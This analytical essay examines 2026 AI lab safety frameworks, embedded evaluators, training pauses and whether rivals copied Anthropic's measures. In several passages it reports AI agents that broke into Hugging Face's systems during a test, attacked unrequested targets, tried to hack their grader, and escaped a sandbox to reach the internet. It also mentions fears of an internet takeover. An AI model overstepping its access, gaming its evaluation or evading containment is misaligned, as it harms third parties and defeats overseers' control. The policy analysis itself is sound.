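| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies had all nine parts: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had only four. One of the three parts that every company adopted is a procedure for changing the policy. This procedure takes almost no effort to include, and a company can use it to weaken the rest of the policy.

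The table also makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. METR lists xAI as having capability thresholds, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" them. Meta, by contrast, promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

METR's table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists no newer one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. OpenAI had said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

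### How similar are the thresholds?

The companies largely agree on which dangers to watch for. The Frontier Model Forum finds that all its members' frameworks cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control.

On biological weapons, even the thresholds are similar. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns a novice with basic relevant training, and G42's concerns someone with only introductory experience in biology.

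The names of the levels can mislead, though, because Microsoft and OpenAI define "Critical" differently. Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education, and Critical if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to build. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help experts create dangerous new threats or that can carry out the whole process themselves.

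The differences are larger for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. If computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean two such gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

OpenAI would reach its Critical threshold if it produced new generations of model in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, perhaps four weeks each, and sustained that pace for several months. Both companies have an alternative threshold based on whether AI can do their researchers' work.

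But OpenAI promises more once a model crosses the threshold, because it would have to halt further development. Anthropic, which has the lower threshold for speed, plans security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, but no automatic halt.

### Tests, reports and outside checks

Anthropic made its testing rules less specific over time. Its first policy required a full assessment every three months and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely.

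In the same update, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was still far from the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI instead kept automated tests with warning scores set beforehand. Setting the scores beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result, although OpenAI's safety group can still decide that a model has not crossed the threshold.

The clearest case of direct copying involves two kinds of report. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework introduced Capability Reports, which collect the evidence on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which assess the protections. Six months later, OpenAI adopted both and acknowledged in a footnote that they paralleled Anthropic's. In another footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its own criteria for which dangers to track. The labs evidently read one another's frameworks,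 and Anthropic's was not the only source of ideas.

Outside checks vary more between labs. OpenAI uses independent testers when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. It must get a public outside review of any report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions themselves. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, must approve them.

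METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of this kind of check. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set as the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

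Readers cannot easily check this disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Outsiders usually get less than that, but the public still has to trust METR.

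### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve policies on how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent.

This is strong evidence that the best practices had not spread. If companies copied whatever their rivals did best, most scores would be near 54 percent, but the typical company earned only a third of the points it could have earned by copying others. No company could have earned the remaining 46 points by copying, because none had the practices needed to earn them.

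The scores cover written policies as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, and they do not measure how the companies behave. A lab might take precautions it has not written down or neglect some that it has. The evaluation found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 version, makes a similar complaint. It considers the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the critique doesn't consider the framework much of a commitment. Without a stated standard, two labs could both promise "sufficient" safeguards and mean quite different things.

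### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because companies don't want to be bound by rules their competitors ignore. For example, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability.

Besides meeting the conditions already mentioned, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

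The condition about overall risk may become easier to meet as the industry becomes less careful. Suppose weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 1 unit of risk. That is a 50 percent increase if rivals' models already pose 2 units, but only 5 percent if they pose 20. If OpenAI judged the increase in proportion to existing risk, it might reject the first and accept the second, even though it would add the same amount of risk in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

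The requirement to stay more protective than a less careful rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the rival's own safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still comply. Two labs with this clause could not undercut each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other, so only a lab without such a rule could drag standards down.

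The need for rigorous confirmation also makes the clause harder to use. Labs struggle to observe their rivals, which usually hinders safety standards but helps here, because a lab cannot easily prove that its rival has done badly enough to justify lowering its own safeguards.

But rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI can therefore respond to weaker standards elsewhere without formally invoking the clause.

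Anthropic's current policy deals with the same situation mainly through disclosure. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry on safety, but unlike OpenAI, it does not make staying safer than the rival a condition of going ahead.

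### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on other labs making the same one. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

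Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with Anthropic's own plans and a separate set of industry recommendations that the company does not promise to follow on its own. The two can differ widely. For AI that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophic harm, which it expects to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND.

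Anthropic gave up the promise because of the collective action problem described in the previous section. It reasoned that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

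Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its overall precautions at least match theirs.

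In the previous section's model, a lab loses little business by being careful in these two cases. In the first, no rival can take its customers, and in the second, all its rivals are being careful too. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where some rivals have weak safeguards, which is the situation it gave as its reason for changing the policy.

A third provision commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any significantly better protection that a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. The company won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Improvements could therefore spread from any lab to Anthropic, though those that are expensive for Anthropic to adopt might not.

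If several labs adopted the rule about careful competitors, they could end up waiting for one another, because each would have to be careful only once it had strong evidence that the others were. At the Paris monetary conference of 1867, several governments similarly preferred gold but would not switch to it until others did. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether these cases apply.

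### What replaced the old promise

Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with dates. It reports on whether it has met these goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it has failed to reach it.

At least one of the goals led to results. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with several months of bug bounty results. Anthropic had said it was only moderately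 confident that it could do this. But it chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result itself, and missing the deadline would not have held back any model.

A harder test came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and a model that crossed it would have needed specified safeguards before Anthropic could continue. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead has to carry out its own plans and report on them.

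It is unclear whether the declaration also triggers the stronger provisions. The rules on delay and outside review apply to models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not base its declaration on its current models. The day before, it had published an assessment in which it tentatively judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the declaration and the assessment can both be true. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications.

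Critics disagree about whether the rewrite was a loss. GovAI worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But it thinks the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent, though they still rely mostly on self-reporting, and it hopes other companies will adopt them. On balance, it would rather companies be honest about their constraints than retain commitments they would not follow.

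This is a reasonable defence if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, but nobody knows whether it would have. Unlike the new policy, the old promise gave employees and outsiders a clear standard to hold the company to. It also let a rival deciding whether to be careful count on at least one competitor being careful too. In the model, that assurance raises *m*, the share of rivals following the measure, and lowers the cost of following.

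Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is less forgiving of the company in general. He credits it with bold stands that involved substantial sacrifice and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He argues that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what is needed.

### How much was imitation?

Anthropic's example probably did more to shape other companies' frameworks than to persuade those companies to publish them. Like the countries that left the silver standard, the companies might have copied one another or responded separately to the same outside pressure. For most of the twelve companies, the timing fits outside pressure better.

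The number of developers with a safety framework rose from three in METR's August 2024 survey to twelve by March 2025, then stayed there for the rest of the year. If each new framework had put more pressure on the companies without one, adoption should have continued after a dozen large developers had joined. A rise after the Seoul summit followed by a halt looks more like companies keeping a promise to governments than like a network effect. The Frontier Model Forum also describes the later frameworks as coming after their developers had signed the Seoul commitments.

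Anthropic may still have influenced what those governments asked for. By the time of the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, which would have made the request easier to agree to. However, METR's proposal might have been enough by itself.

METR also makes it harder to tell who copied whom. It supplied the original concept, publishes sample frameworks, and offers to help labs considering one, so two policies may resemble each other because both drew on METR. OpenAI's first framework came only three months after Anthropic's, so OpenAI could well have been working on it already. OpenAI's 2025 version is stronger evidence of imitation, because in it OpenAI acknowledges the influence of Anthropic and Meta.

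Legal requirements may have changed what OpenAI covers in at least one area where a rival's example did not. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, arguing that the problem needed other solutions. By December, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, but OpenAI did not put persuasion back into its own. OpenAI did include harmful manipulation in the separate framework it wrote for the Californian and European rules in May 2026.

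## What did rivals match when Anthropic acted first in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and other labs had to consider whether their own agents might do something similar. In September Anthropic responded with a specific promise, and within hours OpenAI offered to match it. The second half of 2026 is therefore a useful test of whether one lab's example influences others, though an imperfect one, because the break-in pushed every lab in the same direction.

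The break-in did little damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed some of its own members for the group and tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he argued that every frontier lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

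### Three replies in one day

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps to slow the improvement of labs' models. Each company would let in outside evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

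Embedded evaluators are outside experts with employee-like access to a lab. They check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

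*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

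Only Altman made a commitment. He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk's support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but his post did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Hassabis did not promise to bring in evaluators either. A lab gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown in general terms, so Musk's and Hassabis's replies are weak evidence of what their companies would sacrifice.

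### How much access did evaluators get?

Anthropic began keeping its promise after 33 days. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require them to remove some sensitive findings from their reports.

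Anthropic used that power on METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. To limit the damage, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table let readers see roughly where the gaps were, though some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

OpenAI followed 65 days later, on 16 November, when it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would look for signs that models were covertly working against their developers. METR would search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would monitor and debug training runs, and Transluce would review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

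The assessors describe access that falls well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

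In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its larger pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

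The restrictions on talking to staff drew the most criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

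Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction may matter more, because such models can be dangerous before release, as OpenAI recognises in its own framework. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so the findings will at least reach people with authority over the company.

Assessors also need to be independent of the lab that lets them in. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. He leaves readers to draw their own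 conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

OpenAI matched the idea of embedded evaluators but not the degree of access. Embedding evaluators uses little computing power and doesn't require a lab to delay releasing a model, so in the model of a lab's choice, even a modest penalty for refusing should be enough to spread the practice. The main drawback for a lab is that outsiders may learn commercial secrets, such as how much computing it uses, or find something embarrassing. OpenAI's restrictions and Anthropic's right to remove material from reports both reduce those risks.

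### The White House accord

On 29 September, after Altman's promise but before either programme began, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board.

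Three of these four leave the checking to the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The fourth commits the companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without letting any of them work in its offices, so it is much weaker than the one Anthropic had made 17 days earlier.

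But Google and SpaceXAI, which on 12 September had only endorsed the general direction of Amodei's essay, agreed in the accord to some form of outside check. Complying was probably easy, since large companies already have boards and internal auditors, and the accord set no limit on speed. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Delays in training

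OpenAI stopped training before Anthropic did. It halted for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and paused again in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The September pause covered both training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI said it came "at a real competitive cost".

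Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. He also lists steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment.

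No incident had prompted the delay, so it is a purer case of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures of OpenAI's own security. A lab whose agent has just escaped has reasons to stop even if it doesn't care what rivals or customers think.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

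The estimate is so low because the modelled delay stops only the pretraining run. Researchers keep working with help from existing AI models, and the run can use what they have learned by the time it begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the delay is useful even if those capabilities arrive almost as soon.

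The two figures are also compatible, because they measure different things. Customers choose between models already on sale, so if Anthropic's next model comes out six weeks late, the company could lose business for those six weeks even though its research is only a few days behind. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. But the price had been volatile since the company went public, so one morning's rise is only slight evidence that the delay did the company little harm.

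### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and called Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment.

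In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous stage. If a 14-day wait for each generation added its full length, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. For earlier milestones, Lifland puts the delay at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

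| Milestone | Delay from 14-day waits | Delay from longer waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because every new generation has to wait. These estimates assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. They are also medians with wide uncertainty. Still, on this evidence, the waiting period would slow AI far more, if Anthropic kept it up, than the six-week training delay, which attracted more attention.

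### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

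They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the product is 1/16. Because there are two words, the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. OpenAI had published its own models' scores a week earlier.

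A single number such as perplexity would give labs a common scale, as a weight of gold did for currencies. But labs could compare their scores only if they tested on the same text and none of their models had trained on it. Perplexity also can't measure whether people can still monitor a model, which OpenAI thinks should determine the first threshold.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might eventually fill some of these gaps. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is too harsh for a proposal described as a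 starting point, but OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal as it stands.

### Which measures spread?

By early December, the position was as follows:

| Measure | Who moved first | Response from rivals | In place by early December | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, 12 September | OpenAI promised to match it the same day | Anthropic: employee-like access for METR. OpenAI: narrower pilots | Partly, through the evaluators' reports |
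| White House accord | Six companies together, 29 September | Not applicable | Signed, but voluntary | Partly, through external audits |
| Pausing or delaying training | OpenAI, August and September | Anthropic delayed a run from November | Both companies have done it | Not without inside access |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for research | Anthropic, 30 November | Too early to tell | Announced as an experiment | Not without inside access |
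| Limits on superintelligence | OpenAI, 30 November | Too early to tell | No limit set | OpenAI has named no checker |

None of these measures began at Google, although Google DeepMind's framework had earlier covered harmful manipulation when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not.

The measures that affect a lab's speed are also the hardest to verify. Anthropic announced its training delay after it had begun, and outsiders couldn't know that the run would otherwise have started in November. For the waiting period, Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and only someone inside could see whether researchers were using one too early. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying promises to slow down, and such verification may be their greatest value. If METR can confirm that Anthropic is waiting, rivals don't have to rely on Anthropic's announcements when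 deciding how to respond.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

Labs might avoid the problem of going first by agreeing to slow down together, much as the Scandinavian countries agreed to move to gold together. But companies, unlike governments, are subject to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to release better models more slowly could look like one of these agreements even if its purpose was safety.

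In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, without the government needing to take part. Europe has no equivalent. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

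Plaintiffs have also brought an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives labs a reason to avoid negotiating with each other. A lab can still decide on its own to delay a model, announce the decision and hope that others follow.

Because the law limits private agreements between AI labs, public example matters more for them than it did for countries choosing a currency. The same limits also make it riskier to follow another lab's example. If one lab announces a delay and its rivals soon announce the same delay, a court may have to decide whether they chose separately or had an unwritten agreement.

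A waiver would not bring in labs outside the United States either. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that even perfect matching among American labs would therefore not be enough without an international agreement.

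### Did Anthropic's example cause the matching?

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals is what Altman promised. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a reason to do something about safety, but it didn't require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Altman promised that measure two and a half hours after Amodei published his essay, and called it a great idea. Anthropic's example very probably shaped the form and timing of the promise.

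OpenAI might have acted even if Anthropic had not gone first. Pacing was already a familiar idea inside the labs. In June, three months before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei used the phrase and linked to the statement. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

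Altman announced one costly decision the day before the essay appeared. He said in an interview that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI had also stopped some of its training in August. Both decisions suggest that the company was already changing course after the break-in.

Political pressure was rising too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know their appeals were a bid for favourable regulation. This put each lab under pressure to slow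 down, whatever the other did.

OpenAI may also have been responding more to the government than to Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic. The assessors' limited access also suggests this, since it fits the accord's requirement to work with auditors or evaluators but doesn't meet the promise of employee-like access.

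Anthropic could still have influenced OpenAI through the accord. Amodei's essay preceded it by 17 days, and he later noted that it advocated similar steps across the industry. But external audits are an ordinary idea that officials could have borrowed from banking or accounting, and nothing shows that they took it from Amodei.

Like the fall in silver's price, the Hugging Face break-in could have prompted everyone to act at once without anyone following a leader. Amodei gives it as one of his two main reasons for writing, so it influenced Anthropic, the supposed leader, as well as the followers.

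Training delays are the weakest evidence of Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI delayed first. Anthropic might have been following OpenAI, but Amodei says Anthropic delayed because it had set itself a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models.

The 14-day waiting period should be a better test. No incident prompted it, the accord doesn't require it, and it is specific enough that a copy would be recognisable. If Google or OpenAI adopted a similar wait without a new accident or law, that would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than Altman's promise was.

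## What could make refusing a safety standard costly?

Rivals are unlikely to copy Anthropic's 14-day wait, or any other burdensome measure, unless refusing hurts them. In the model of a lab's choice, this harm is the penalty *P*, but the model doesn't specify who would impose it. It could be the people a lab wants to hire, its customers, its investors and insurers, or governments.

### Recruits and the "Race to the Top"

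In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay in November 2026, Amodei argued that ordinary competition can spread good practice, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". One lab shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity leads other labs to adopt it. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

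His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many joined because of a particular practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

A few researchers could be enough to make refusing costly. Suppose 100 researchers have offers from two labs, only one of which has embedded evaluators, and 10 of them care enough about this to choose that lab. If hiring its next choice instead costs the other lab 0.1 each time, in the units of the earlier model, its total penalty is 1. It would then publish a safety framework at a cost of 0.5, but not adopt a safeguard at a cost of 2.

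Candidates can only turn a lab down over a missing practice if another attractive lab has that practice and is hiring. This is probably one reason Amodei thinks the leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, although he says companies that aren't leading can also do this to some extent. He admits a tension, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field as rivals hurry to catch the leader.

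Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Confirming that would require knowing how AI would have developed without Anthropic. His evidence about hiring is also hard to check, since he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Rivals that become interested in a practice may still decide against it.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less encouraging. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Such promises are the most expensive kind to keep, and any pressure from recruits was too weak to protect them, even at Anthropic, which says it benefits most from that pressure.

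Many people at rival labs care about the issue. By late July, 330 OpenAI employees and 191 Google employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, along with 533 from Anthropic. But signing a statement is much easier than refusing a job. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one reason for leaving was the difficulty of containing models that hack their way to a goal. Herbert-Voss left to found a security company rather than to join a safer lab.

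### Customers

Amodei says customers sometimes create a similar pressure. Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has itself created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for some kinds of safety. A model that doesn't do what its users ask is a worse product, so a lab can earn back what it spends on fixing the problem.

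Customers have less reason to pay for protecting other people. Buying its AI from another company would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

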